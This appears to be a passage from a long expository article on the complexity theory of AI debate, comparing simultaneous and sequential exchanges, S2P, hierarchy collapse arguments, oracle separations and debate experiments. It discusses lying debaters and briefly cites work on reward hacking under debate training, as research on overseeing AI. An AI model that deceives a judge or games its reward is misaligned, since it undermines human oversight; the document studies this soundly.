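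If k keys are enough, the yes-side submits them and can't lose. If not, the no-side needs a short list of locks that defeats every possible ring of k keys. Some lock must defeat at least 1/n of the rings. If every lock defeated fewer, n/log n rings drawn at random would fail to open any given lock with probability below 2⁻ⁿ. Some collection of n/log n rings would then open all 2ⁿ locks, which the promise rules out. So the no-side writes that lock down, sets aside the rings it defeats, and repeats with the rest. After polynomially many locks, no rings are left.

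### What happens without a gap

The lists work only if ε is smaller than half the gap. A gap of 0.02 instead of 1/3 would require lists of about 3.5 million arguments. The gap can shrink as questions get longer, but no faster than one over some polynomial. The lists then stay polynomial in length, whereas an exponentially small gap would require exponentially long ones.

Without a gap, the rule might be that the answer is yes when the value is at least 1/2 and no otherwise. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor showed in 1995 that computing the exact value of such a game is EXP-complete. EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. It contains PSPACE and is probably larger. So in theory, a single simultaneous exchange without a gap can decide everything that a debate with many rounds can, and perhaps more.

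Fortnow and colleagues give a proof that shows where this power comes from. They write an exponentially long computation as a circuit of OR and AND gates with m wires, where m can be exponential in the length of the question. The yes-side claims that the circuit outputs 1, and its argument names one wire and the bit it carries. The no-side's argument names one rule for the judge to apply. For an OR gate, for example, the yes-side loses a point if it said the output wire carries 1, gains a point if it said either input wire carries 1, and otherwise scores nothing. Other rules penalise the yes-side for naming some wires more often than others, for misreporting the circuit's inputs, and for saying that the final output is 0.

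If the circuit outputs 1, the yes-side can pick a wire at random, report its value truthfully, and at least break even on average against every rule. If the circuit outputs 0, every mixed strategy loses on average to some rule. The yes-side's probabilities therefore encode an entire exponential computation, even though each argument reveals only one wire.

The judge can't use this, because if the yes-side reports every wire truthfully except the last, its lie comes up on average only once in m debates. With 2¹⁰⁰ wires, the judge would have to repeat the debate about 10³⁰ times to hear the lie once.

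S2P also cannot distinguish a tiny chance of winning from no chance, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. In a Pi-2 problem, the no-side makes a claim and the yes-side needs a good reply to it. In a blind exchange, the yes-side can still guess a reply. If every claim has a good reply, a random guess of 100 bits succeeds with a chance of at least about one in 10³⁰. If some claim has no good reply, the no-side submits it and the chance is zero. A judge who could distinguish these cases could settle every problem in Pi-2 without letting anyone reply.

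Feigenbaum notes that the gap makes no difference when both players see everything that happens. Debates with polynomially many open statements decide exactly PSPACE with or without the gap. In a blind exchange, removing the gap raises the class from S2P to EXP, but only for a judge who can measure probabilities to exponential precision. No judge can do this, so S2P is the relevant limit.

### Doing without the debaters

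Fortnow and colleagues give an algorithm that computes lists this short using coin flips and an NP oracle. It simulates both debaters playing the same game repeatedly.

The no-side starts by giving all its arguments equal weight. In each round, the yes-side picks the argument that does best against the no-side's current mix. The no-side then multiplies the weight of each argument that lost to this pick by a number slightly below 1, which gradually shifts the mix towards arguments that lose less often. This procedure is called multiplicative weights. Freund and Schapire proved that after T rounds, each side's average play is within 3√(ln N / T) of optimal. For 1,000-bit arguments and an error of 0.1, that takes about 624,000 rounds.

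The algorithm can't store a weight for each of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arguments, so it records the yes-side's past picks and computes weights as needed. This record is enough because an argument's weight depends only on how many of those picks have beaten it. To sample an argument by weight, the algorithm in effect gives each argument a number of lottery tickets proportional to its weight and draws one at random. With an NP oracle and coin flips, it can do this without listing all the tickets.

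To find the yes-side's best argument, the algorithm draws a sample of, say, 1,000 of the no-side's arguments and asks the oracle whether any argument beats at least 500 of them. It adjusts the 500 up or down to find the highest possible score, then asks more questions of the same kind to find an argument with that score. At the end, the algorithm asks the oracle whether any argument does much better than it should against either final list. If one does, the draws were unlucky, and the algorithm reports a failure. The algorithm has a small probability of failing, but it never gives a wrong answer.

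The algorithm produces the near-optimal lists and gives a second proof that S2P lies inside ZPP^NP, which Cai had proved by other means in *S_2^p ⊆ ZPP^NP*. A judge who can flip coins and get truthful answers to NP questions therefore doesn't need the two debaters, because she can work out who would have won.

A single AI adviser couldn't necessarily replace the two debaters. An untrusted adviser can prove each yes answer to an NP query, but the judge has to take each no on trust. When each debater submits a full transcript of a computation with an NP oracle, the opponent's transcript exposes a false no.

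The algorithm can also partly solve the smaller-circuit problem that illustrated Sigma-2, without a claim and a reply. If the smallest equivalent circuit has size s and there are n input wires, the algorithm can find an equivalent circuit of size roughly n × s, which may be about n times larger than necessary. It sets up a game in which one side submits a circuit of some fixed size and the other submits an input on which that circuit might be wrong. If the first side can win at least three quarters of the time, there is a short list of circuits such that, on every input, most of them are right. Combining them by majority vote gives one correct circuit.

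The algorithm is consistent with Fortnow's theorem that finding an irrefutable argument can be much harder than deciding who has one. It finds a list of arguments from which a random choice beats any opposing argument, say, nine times in ten. Each argument on the list may still lose to some opposing argument before the original judge, and finding such a list is easier than finding an argument that always wins.

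If an algorithm with an NP oracle could estimate the value of every such game without randomness, S2P would equal P^NP. Fortnow and colleagues showed that such an algorithm would also imply that EXP^NP, the exponential-time version of P^NP, contains problems that no polynomial-size circuits can solve. They took this as a sign that removing the randomness from the known algorithm would be difficult.

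### AI systems as oracles

Nobody has an NP oracle, but an AI debater can do something similar on a smaller scale by looking for the argument that would have done best against a record of its opponent's arguments. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models AI debate as a repeated game with an enormous number of possible arguments, in which each debater has a "best-response oracle" of this kind.

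Being able to find good responses is not enough, in general, to get near an equilibrium quickly. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, proved that players who can only look up verdicts and ask for best responses may need about √N steps, where N is the number of possible arguments, even if each lookup and each response takes a single step. For 1,000-bit arguments, √N is about 10¹⁵⁰. An algorithm with an NP oracle avoids this limit because it can give the oracle the judge's program and ask other questions about the program, including those needed to draw arguments at random.

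Adding randomness to the best response also escapes the limit. Kalai and Vempala's method, Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, gives every argument a random bonus before picking the one with the highest total. A player's regret is how much more it would have won with the best single argument in hindsight. With N arguments, this method's regret averages about √(ln N / T) per round after T rounds. If both debaters keep their average regret low, their average play approaches an equilibrium. The number of rounds needed grows with the length of the arguments rather than with their number. *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle* (2018) likewise shows that a slightly stronger oracle removes the need for exponential computation.

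Chen and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge. The debaters could read a passage that the judge could not, and they argued for two different answers to a question about it, for up to five rounds. The researchers added randomness by distorting the scores the debaters received from the judge, making the debaters' word choices less predictable, or both. On 100 questions, the judge chose the correct answer more often with both kinds of randomness than with neither (p = 0.045, one-tailed). This is weak evidence, because the researchers compared three noisy settings with the same control, and the result would not be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Distorting one score is also very different from giving every possible argument its own random bonus.

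Most strings of 1,000 bits are gibberish, which might make the search easier. In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) assume that a small unknown set of arguments does better than all the rest, whatever the opponent submits. Their basic algorithm starts with one argument and keeps adding best responses. Only arguments in this set can be best responses, so the algorithm never adds any others, and its regret depends on the size of the set instead of N. The assumption is plausible for separating relevant sentences from nonsense, but it is less helpful for choosing among relevant arguments, which is the difficult part of a debate.

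Current models can find best responses in small games. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), ten models played 27 games small enough for researchers to compute the equilibrium, and the frontier models broke even against it. 99% of the time, GPT-6 Astra chose an action that gave up nothing against equilibrium play. But a player can break even against an equilibrium without playing one. Someone who always chooses rock breaks even against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, but would lose every game to an opponent who noticed and always played paper. These results are therefore better evidence that models can find best responses than that they can randomize with the right probabilities.

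In a real debate, nobody can compute the equilibrium to check whether training has reached it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) points out that a steady win rate doesn't show that it has, because both debaters may still be changing in ways that cancel out. The researchers therefore also matched each debater against slightly earlier and slightly later versions of its opponent.

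Lechner et al. object that Chen et al. and Buzaglo et al. both assume the equilibrium answer is correct and the debaters never have to learn how the judge decides. In their own model, debaters take turns, face a new question each time and learn about an unknown judge only from its verdicts. In some cases, competing debaters never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes.

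Wrong verdicts do more damage in this model than false labels do in ordinary learning from labelled examples, where k false labels cause a good learner to make about k extra mistakes, plus a term that matters less and less over time. Lechner and colleagues show that for any constant d above 1, there are debates in which the debaters would learn after d mistakes with a reliable judge, but k wrong verdicts force them to make on the order of d × k. The debaters never see the true answer, so a wrong verdict can mislead them about many later questions. Averaging over lists does not prevent this, because the k wrong verdicts can fall wherever they do the most harm.

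## Why arguing before seeing the other side lowers the ceiling

Suppose two debaters can see a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and each of its million cells holds a 0 or a 1. The judge can't see the table but can look up one cell. The question is whether any row consists entirely of ones. (This is not a win table. It holds the facts that the debate is about, not the judge's verdicts.)

In a sequential exchange, the yes-side names a row, the no-side sees that choice and names a column, and the judge looks up the cell where they meet. The yes-side wins if the cell holds a 1. If there is an all-ones row, the yes-side names it and can't lose. Otherwise, every row contains a zero, and the no-side names the column of a zero in the chosen row. A row or column number takes about 10 bits, so the judge reads about 21 bits, including the cell. That is close to the minimum for any debate. *Debate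 is efficient with your time* shows that if the answer depends on all n cells, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, which is 20 for a million cells.

Now suppose both sides write blind. The yes-side can still name its all-ones row, because nothing the no-side submits can refute it. But when there is no such row, the no-side doesn't know which row the yes-side will name. It has to list a zero for every one of the 1,000 rows, so its argument grows from about 10 bits to about 10,000. The judge finds the no-side's entry for the row that the yes-side named and checks that cell. The judge still reads only 21 bits, so the extra work falls entirely on the no-side.

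No other strategy would let the no-side write much less. There are 1,000¹⁰⁰⁰ tables with exactly one zero in each row, and the correct answer for all of them is no. Once the no-side has submitted its argument, the judge can look at only 1,000 different cells, one for each row the yes-side might name. Those cells must include all 1,000 zeros. If one zero were left out, changing it to a 1 would create an all-ones row that the judge could not detect, and the no-side would still win every time even though the correct answer would now be yes. Each argument therefore works for only one of these tables, so the no-side needs 1,000¹⁰⁰⁰ different arguments, and it takes 9,966 bits to tell that many apart.

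With 1,000 columns, a judge could read the whole row that the yes-side names and would not need the no-side. No judge could do this with 2¹⁰⁰ rows and 2¹⁰⁰ columns. A sequential exchange still works at that size, because a row number is only 100 bits long and the judge can use a program that computes any single cell. But the no-side's blind list would be about 10³² bits long, too long for anyone to write.

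### Plans and objections

The rows can stand for plans and the columns for objections, with a 1 wherever the plan survives the objection. The question is then whether some plan survives every objection. For example, a city might ask whether it can lay out its power lines, within a fixed budget, so that no single storm cuts off the supply. The judge can simulate one layout in one storm, but there are too many layouts and storms to try them all. If the no-side reads the proposed layout first, it can look for a storm that hits the layout's weak point. If it has to argue before seeing the layout, it must prepare for every layout the yes-side might propose, and each may have a different weak point.

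A blind exchange is enough if one short list of objections covers every plan. If every affordable layout runs through one of five valleys, the no-side can list five storms, one for each valley. More generally, a short list exists whenever some rule for drawing a storm at random gives a reasonable chance of defeating any given layout. Suppose that chance is at least 1% and there are 2¹⁰⁰ layouts. The probability that a list of 7,000 storms drawn this way misses a given layout is below 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so at least one such list covers every layout. Conversely, if a list of k storms covers every layout, a storm drawn at random from the list has at least a 1/k chance of defeating any given layout.

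Russell and Sundaram used a list of this kind to show that S2P contains MA. The main step removes the judge's coin flips. Suppose the judge's test uses a random string of r bits, and nearly every string passes if the answer is yes and nearly every string fails if it is no. The yes-side submits a plan of r strings, and the no-side submits r² strings, each an objection. The judge combines plan strings with objections bit by bit, as in Fortnow and colleagues' trick for replacing coin flips. The yes-side wins if, for every objection, at least one string in its plan passes the test when combined with that objection.

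When the answer is no, a random string used as an objection defeats any given plan almost every time. There are 2^(r²) possible plans, and a list of r² objections can defeat them all. With r = 100, a list of 10,000 objections can defeat all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ plans. When the answer is yes, some plan of r strings survives every possible objection.

The no-side could also submit a rule for finding the objection. If the zero in row 1 is in column 1, the zero in row 2 is in column 2, and so on, the no-side only has to write "same number". For a real planning problem, the rule might be a program that takes a layout and returns a damaging storm. The judge would run it on the yes-side's layout and check the result.

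If polynomial-size circuits could solve NP problems, the no-side could always do this, because finding an objection to a given plan is an NP problem. A single simultaneous exchange could then decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a result Cai credits to Samik Sengupta. Theorists widely believe that no such circuits exist. In the hidden table, the count of 9,966 bits applies to rules as well as lists, because a table with no pattern has no short rule.

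### The argument from collapse

The count assumes a judge who looks up one cell. A polynomial-time judge can do much more, and in particular can study the program that fills in the table. Nobody has proved directly that such a judge can't settle every question about plans and objections from blind arguments. The case against it rests on what would follow if it could:

1. S2P lies inside both Sigma-2 and Pi-2, because an irrefutable argument wins in either speaking order.
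2. Some Sigma-2 problems are complete, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can convert any other Sigma-2 question into one of theirs. A general version of the question about plans and objections is complete.
3. Suppose a judge could decide a complete problem from two blind arguments. By converting questions first, such judges could decide every Sigma-2 problem. All of Sigma-2 would lie inside S2P, and therefore inside Pi-2.
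4. Swapping the roles of the two sides shows that all of Pi-2 would also lie inside Sigma-2. The two classes would be equal.
5. If they are equal, a debate with three statements is no more powerful than one with two. Suppose the yes-side speaks first. After its opening, a claim by the no-side and a reply by the yes-side remain. That remainder is a Pi-2 question, so a different judge could settle it with the yes-side speaking first. The yes-side would then speak twice in a row and could merge its two statements into one. The same step shortens debates with four statements, five, and so on.

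So if a single simultaneous exchange could decide a Sigma-2-complete problem, Sigma-2 would equal Pi-2 and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The same inference works at every level, and *A Downward Collapse within the Polynomial Hierarchy* uses it to conclude that the whole hierarchy equals Sigma-k if Sigma-k equals Pi-k. Here the hierarchy would collapse further, to S2P, which lies inside ZPP^NP. A judge with coins and an NP oracle could then decide any question in the hierarchy without debaters.

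Theorists have proved each of these steps. The argument's only unproved assumption is that the hierarchy does not collapse to its second level. The argument applies only to the hardest Sigma-2 questions, so it doesn't show that a reply helps with questions that can be settled in either speaking order. Fortnow's view that S2P is smaller than Sigma-2 ∩ Pi-2 needs separate support.

### Exact counting

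Longer debates can count enormous collections by repeated halving, but each halving requires a reply. In a blind exchange, one side might claim that a formula has 5,000,000,000 satisfying assignments and the other that it has 5,000,000,001. The judge can't tell who is right by comparing the two numbers. The judge also can't check a count the way it could check a submitted assignment when the question was about the largest satisfying one.

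A similar argument shows that no judge is likely to get around this:

1. Suppose a judge could decide from blind arguments whether a formula has at least k satisfying assignments, for any k.
2. An algorithm that could ask such questions could find the exact count by binary search. With 100 variables, it would need at most 101 questions.
3. S2P is closed under repeated queries, as Russell and Sundaram proved with their paired transcripts. A single exchange could therefore settle anything that a polynomial-time algorithm can work out from exact counts.
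4. By Toda's theorem, this includes the entire polynomial hierarchy.
5. The hierarchy would then lie inside S2P, and so would collapse to its second level.

As before, the only unproved part is the belief that there is no collapse. The result covers only exact counts. Approximate counts are much less powerful, as far as anyone knows.

Counting can replace a whole debate because an exact count shows whether a number is odd or even. To find out whether a formula has any satisfying assignment, an algorithm can pick some of the formula's variables at random and require that an even number of them be true. Each such requirement removes about half of the satisfying assignments. After the right number of requirements, there is a fair chance that exactly one assignment is left, which makes the count odd. If the formula had no satisfying assignments, the count stays at zero, which is even. An algorithm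 that tries different numbers of requirements, several times each, will therefore almost certainly get an odd count if a satisfying assignment exists, and will never get one if none exists.

The same method can replace each "there is" and "for every" in a question from the hierarchy with a count. These counts are nested, but a single odd-or-even count can combine them. Regan and Royer simplified Toda's proof in *On Closure Properties of Bounded 2-Sided Error Complexity Classes* (1993). *Almost-⊕P = BP·⊕P and a Random-Oracle Proof of Toda's Theorem* (2026) gives another version, in which the random choices come from an infinite random table instead of coin flips.

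### Separations that need no assumption

Suppose the judge has no program to study and can only look up cells in a table with exponentially many rows and columns, which is a kind of oracle. Theorists can then prove, without assuming anything about the hierarchy, that a reply helps.

A debate about the table then corresponds to a logical formula over its cells, with OR for "there is" and AND for "for every". Take a tiny table with a and b in its top row and c and d in its bottom row. It has an all-ones row if (a AND b) OR (c AND d). This matches a debate in which the yes-side picks a row and the no-side then picks a cell in it. For the no-side to speak first, the AND has to be on the outside:

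(a OR c) AND (a OR d) AND (b OR c) AND (b OR d)

Each way of choosing one cell from every row gives one bracket, so a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns gives 1,000¹⁰⁰⁰ brackets, the same number as before. The numbers match because, to show that the formula is false, the no-side has to name a bracket that contains only zeros, which means naming a zero in every row.

*Oracle Separations for RPH* (2025) describes the general method, which is to prove that any formula or circuit of a certain shape must be very large to compute some function, and then show that a debate of the corresponding kind would give a smaller one. In 1979, Baker and Selman built an oracle that separates Sigma-2 from Pi-2. S2P lies inside both classes even when everyone can consult the oracle, so with that oracle no blind exchange can decide every Sigma-2 question. In 1986, Håstad proved the circuit bounds needed to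 separate all levels of the hierarchy.

Those oracles were specially built, but Rossman, Servedio and Tan (2015) proved in *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* that almost any oracle will do. If a coin flip decides every cell, then with probability 1 each level of the hierarchy is strictly larger than the one below. Their proof uses nested versions of the row question, with a fixed number of alternations between AND and OR. Even a very large circuit with the opposite order of alternation gets the answer right for barely more than half of all possible tables. So reversing the order leaves a judge who can only look up cells little better off than if she had guessed.

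Istrate (2026) strengthened this result in *Separations with Immunity Relative to a Random Oracle in Computational Complexity*. Istrate proved that, with a random oracle, some Sigma-2 problem has infinitely many yes-cases, but no Pi-2 debate can accept infinitely many of them without also accepting a no-case. The failure is therefore not limited to a few awkward cases. Since S2P lies inside Pi-2, the same limit applies to blind exchanges. Istrate also proved that debates with any fixed number of statements face this limit on some problems about whether a count is odd or even.

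These results do not automatically hold without oracles. Chang and colleagues refuted theorists' hope that whatever holds for a random oracle also holds in general. They showed that some coNP problems have no interactive proof, in which a judge with coins questions a single prover, when there is a random oracle, even though every coNP problem has one without an oracle. This is because a judge can manipulate a formula or program algebraically but can only look things up in an oracle. So the oracle separations rule out an all-purpose method for turning a claim and a reply into two blind arguments, but they do not rule out a method that exploits the structure of particular questions.

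Restricting the judge to lookups may suit some real debates better than it suits mathematics, especially if AI's advantage is mostly that it knows more facts, as Lechner and colleagues expect. If a debate depends on which of a million archived documents contradict a claim, the judge can open a document but has no formula that generates the archive.

The oracle evidence is weaker for questions that can be settled whichever side speaks first. Russell and Sundaram constructed a pair of tables in which the first has an all-ones row exactly when every row of the second contains a one. The yes-side can open by naming an all-ones row in the first table, and the no-side can open by naming an all-zeros row in the second. They proved that no blind exchange can settle the question, but only for judges whose verdict never changes from yes to no when a zero in the oracle becomes a one. They left open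 whether the same holds for unrestricted judges.

### Five pieces of evidence, two disclosures

The results so far concern questions that grow without limit, but *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) compares speaking orders in a model small enough to work out by hand. Each of five pieces of evidence supports one side or the other, which gives 32 possible cases. The judge wants to rule for the side with at least three pieces but knows none of them. The debaters know all five. The judge has time for only two disclosures in total and can decide in advance how to interpret them.

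The debaters in the model cannot lie. A debater can disclose a piece only if it really supports his side, so all the judge's errors come from pieces that weren't disclosed. This makes the judge's task much easier than in AI debate, where a debater can say anything.

| Who makes the two disclosures | Fewest errors in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One debater makes both | 4 |
| Each debater makes one, simultaneously | 5 |
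| One debater makes one, then the other replies | 3 |

If a single debater speaks, the obvious rule is that he wins by disclosing any two pieces, but he then wins wrongly in all ten cases where he has exactly two. The judge can do better by dividing the evidence into two groups, say pieces 1 to 3 and pieces 4 and 5, and requiring both disclosures to come from the same group. A debater with three pieces always has two in one group, so he wins whenever he should. He wins wrongly only in the four cases where he has exactly two pieces and both are in the same group.

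For simultaneous disclosures, one of the best rules places the five pieces in a circle. Debater 2 wins if he discloses a piece next to debater 1's. Suppose pieces 1 and 2 support debater 1 and the other three support debater 2, who should therefore win. Piece 5 beats piece 1, and piece 3 beats piece 2, but debater 2 doesn't know which of the two his opponent will disclose, so he has to guess and loses half the time. Ten of the 32 cases require a guess like this, so the judge makes five errors on average. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that no rule for simultaneous disclosures does better.

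Letting debater 2 reply under this same rule would not reduce the errors. He would always win the five cases in which he deserves to win and now has to guess, but he would also always win the other five, in which he deserves to lose. The judge needs a new rule that takes the reply into account. Glazer and Rubinstein give this one:

| Debater 1's opening piece | Replies that win for debater 2 | Replies that lose |
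|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 3, 5 | 1, 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 3 |
| 5 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |

Debater 1 can force a win only if he has both a piece and every piece that would defeat it. He can win with pieces 1 and 2, for example, because his opponent can't reply to piece 1 with piece 2. The judge errs in three cases. Debater 1 wins wrongly if he has only pieces 1 and 2 or only pieces 3 and 4, and he loses wrongly if he has pieces 1, 3 and 5.

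To see why at least three errors are unavoidable, call an opening together with all the replies that defeat it a winning set. Debater 1 has five possible openings, so there are at most five winning sets. He should win all ten cases where he has exactly three pieces, but he wins only those where his pieces include a winning set. A winning set of three pieces covers one of these cases. A winning set of two covers three, but also lets him win wrongly when he has only those two pieces. A winning set of one causes at least five errors. If no winning set has one or two pieces, at least five of the ten cases go wrong. If there are no sets of one and exactly one set of two, there are at least three wrong losses and one wrong win. With two sets of two, there are at least one wrong loss and two wrong wins. With three or more, there are at least three wrong wins.

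Blanchenay (2010), in *Sequential versus simultaneous debates*, says that arguing in sequence has an advantage because the correct side can corner its opponent more easily. The judge can also learn from which reply a debater chooses. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine arguing that one television channel was better than another, after an opponent had quoted an expert's report for Tuesday. The reports for Wednesday and Thursday both favoured the student, who had time to quote only one. About 69% chose Wednesday. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that a listener would take a reply about Thursday as an admission that Wednesday's report was unfavourable. A debater who writes without seeing the other side's argument can't send or avoid such a signal, because nobody knows which piece of evidence he would be replying to.

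But the advantage of replying can disappear under a simpler rule. The best sequential rule is hard to remember and has no natural justification, and Glazer and Rubinstein also tried one that people could state in ordinary language. The five pieces of evidence were about cities, two of them in the Far East, and a reply counted only if it came from the same group as the opening. This rule makes seven errors, more than the best rule for a single speaker. So a judge who can't follow a complicated rule may do worse with a reply than without one.

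Glazer and Rubinstein note that a sequential exchange produces no errors if the first debater can make a claim that might be false. The first debater lists three pieces of evidence that he says support him, and the other debater wins by showing that one of them does not. This is a small version of a claim and a reply in Sigma-2, and only one piece of evidence has to be disclosed. If the other debater chose his piece without seeing the list, he would have to guess which of the three claims was false.

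A blind exchange could also avoid every error if the judge could check one piece herself. Each debater would list three of the five pieces, claiming that they support him. The two lists must share at least one piece, and the judge could check it. The debater who really has a majority can list three that do support him, so any shared piece must support him too. This is the same approach as submitting two full transcripts and checking the first point where they disagree, and it works because a complete case is short enough to write down.

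### Committing to a claim

A single simultaneous exchange makes each debater commit to a claim and a whole argument for it at the same time. Her opponent's commitment to a specific claim would help an honest debater by showing her what to refute, but she has to commit to her own argument before she sees that claim, so she can't write her argument to refute it.

In a 2018 experiment with images of handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues tested the effect of committing to a claim. The debaters took turns revealing pixels and saw each other's choices. In one version, the liar won if the judge favoured any wrong digit at the end. In the other, the liar had to name a wrong digit before the first pixel was revealed and get the judge to favour that digit. The table shows how often the honest debater won, averaged over both speaking orders.

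| Pixels revealed | Liar free to change digit | Liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In both versions, the liar needs the judge to end up rating some wrong digit above the right one. If the liar doesn't have to commit to a digit first, it can wait to see which of the nine wrong digits the revealed pixels resemble, so the honest debater has to guard against all nine. Once the liar has committed, the honest debater can choose pixels that distinguish the right digit from that one alternative. Irving and colleagues also attribute the improvement to having fewer arguments to cover.

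The liar could still try every wrong digit, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. They averaged three runs for each lie to keep lucky games from inflating the liar's score. Without that averaging, the honest debater won slightly less often, 83.8% of the time with four pixels and 87.7% with six.

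This is an early result on a toy task. The debaters were search programs that could test their moves on the classifier that judged them, and neither could lie about a pixel. Many of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, if the rules had allowed it. Knowing the opponent's claim helped only when the honest debater could answer it.

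In a yes-or-no question, both sides have committed to an answer, but "yes" may be too vague to refute. In the hidden table, the no-side knows its opponent will say there is an all-ones row, but doesn't know which row. If the yes-side had to announce the row before anyone argued, the no-side could again name a single column, which takes about 10 bits. Similarly, in the holiday debate, once Bob has committed to Bali, Alice can write about the late passport even if she hasn't heard his reasons for going there.

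## What more rounds or the judge's own questions add

In a single simultaneous exchange, the debaters speak only once and can't read each other's arguments, and the judge can't ask them anything. Letting one side reply raises what the debate can decide by only one level, to Sigma-2 or Pi-2, which is still far below PSPACE as far as anyone knows. Adding more rounds raises it to PSPACE, even if both sides speak at the same time in every round. Letting the judge ask each debater one private question also raises it to PSPACE, even if neither debater sees what the other wrote.

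### Halving a disputed count

In the prime-counting debate of Irving and colleagues, Alice splits her total into two halves, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. Suppose she claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are really six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The debate might go like this:

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
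| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge divides 15 by 3 and rules against Alice. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but Bob would have kept picking the half that contained it. He would have had no wrong half to pick if she had told the truth throughout.

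For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, the debate takes 100 splits, while the best counting algorithm Irving and colleagues knew of takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁵.

Each time Bob picks a half, Alice no longer has to defend the other one. If she had to write her argument before hearing from him, she would have to include a count for every range he might pick, and with 2¹⁰⁰ numbers there are about 2¹⁰¹ such ranges.

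### What each round is worth

Suppose a file contains a million bits, and the judge can look up any of them, one at a time. The yes-side claims that the file's parity is odd, meaning that it contains an odd number of ones, and the no-side claims that the parity is even. Without debaters, the judge would have to look at every bit, because changing any one of them changes the answer.

In one blind exchange, each side divides the file into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 bits and states the parity of every block. Each side's list has to add up to the answer it is defending, so the two lists differ on at least one block. The judge reads the 1,000 bits of the first block where they differ. The truthful side wins because it is right about every block.

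With two exchanges, the sides start with 100 blocks of 10,000 bits. Once they know which block they disagree about, they both divide it into 100 pieces of 100 bits, and the judge reads one piece. More exchanges reduce the work further:

| Simultaneous exchanges | Parities each side states per exchange | Hidden bits the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 32 | 31 |
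| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 |

A cleverer judge could not do much better with one exchange, and the proof doesn't rely on any belief about the polynomial hierarchy. For a judge who can only look up bits, a single exchange corresponds to a circuit with three layers of gates. Håstad's circuit bounds already implied that such a circuit must be enormous to compute parity. Paturi, Pudlák and Zane later proved a tight bound of roughly 2^√n for n bits, as *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026) notes. A version of their result in *Circuit Depth Reductions* (2018) applies directly to debate:

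1. Suppose the judge never reads more than k of the n hidden bits. Take one argument that the yes-side might submit, and call a file safe if this argument wins on it whatever the no-side submits. The no-side can only win through what the judge finds in some k bits. So a file is safe exactly when it avoids certain forbidden patterns, each involving at most k bits.
2. Every safe file has an odd number of ones, since otherwise the yes-side could win with a false claim. Flipping any single bit makes the number even, so the changed file is not safe.
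3. So for each bit of a safe file, there is a forbidden pattern that the file would match if that bit alone were flipped. Anyone who knows the pattern's other bits can work out this one.
4. Write the safe file down in a random order, skipping every bit that the earlier ones determine in this way. Each bit comes last in its pattern with probability at least 1/k, so on average this skips at least n/k bits.
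5. There can therefore be at most 2^(n − n/k) safe files for any one argument. Since 2^(n−1) files have an odd number of ones, the yes-side needs at least 2^(n/k − 1) different arguments, and it takes n/k − 1 bits to tell that many apart.

If the judge reads 1,000 of a million bits, each side must write at least 999 bits. The blind exchange above needs exactly 999, because the last block's parity follows from the other 999 parities and the side's claim. If the judge reads only 100 bits, each side must write at least 9,999. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (2022) proves the same trade-off for a closely related problem.

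This proof doesn't assume that the no-side is blind, so it also applies if the no-side reads the yes-side's list before replying. The reply then needs only about ten bits, enough to name a block, but the opening still needs 999. The opening can be shorter only if the yes-side can speak again after learning where the disagreement is. Håstad's bounds for deeper circuits show that the other rows of the table are also the best possible, up to a constant factor.

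### Many rounds of simultaneous statements

Debates with r simultaneous exchanges can settle anything that r alternating statements can, because the debaters can take turns sending an empty message while the other speaks. Speaking at the same time is therefore not what keeps a single exchange below PSPACE.

Debates with r simultaneous rounds can't decide more than debates with r + 1 alternating statements. If the correct side can always win a simultaneous debate, it can still win if its opponent gets to read its statement first. We can therefore let the yes-side speak first in round one, the no-side first in round two, and so on. The no-side then speaks last in round one and first in round two, so its two statements merge into one. The same happens between later rounds, leaving r + 1 alternating statements. For r = 1, this is the earlier result that S2P lies inside Sigma-2, and starting with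 the no-side instead gives Pi-2.

Simultaneous debate with polynomially many rounds decides exactly PSPACE, the same class as alternating debate, at least when the correct side has a strategy that always wins.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in 2019. They had both debaters move at the same time, partly because they worried that going first or last might be an advantage. In a round, the debaters simultaneously submit arguments of two to four claims each, then simultaneously object to each other's arguments. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round. In the paper's example, one debater says there are nine primes up to 20 and the other says eight. They next disagree about whether there are five or four up to 10, and then about whether there are two or one between 5 and 10.

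### Questioning a single prover

A judge who can ask random questions doesn't need an opponent to find the error. The theorem IP = PSPACE states that a single untrusted prover can convince such a judge of the correct answer to any PSPACE problem, and has only a tiny chance of convincing her of a wrong one. The method replaces true and false with numbers.

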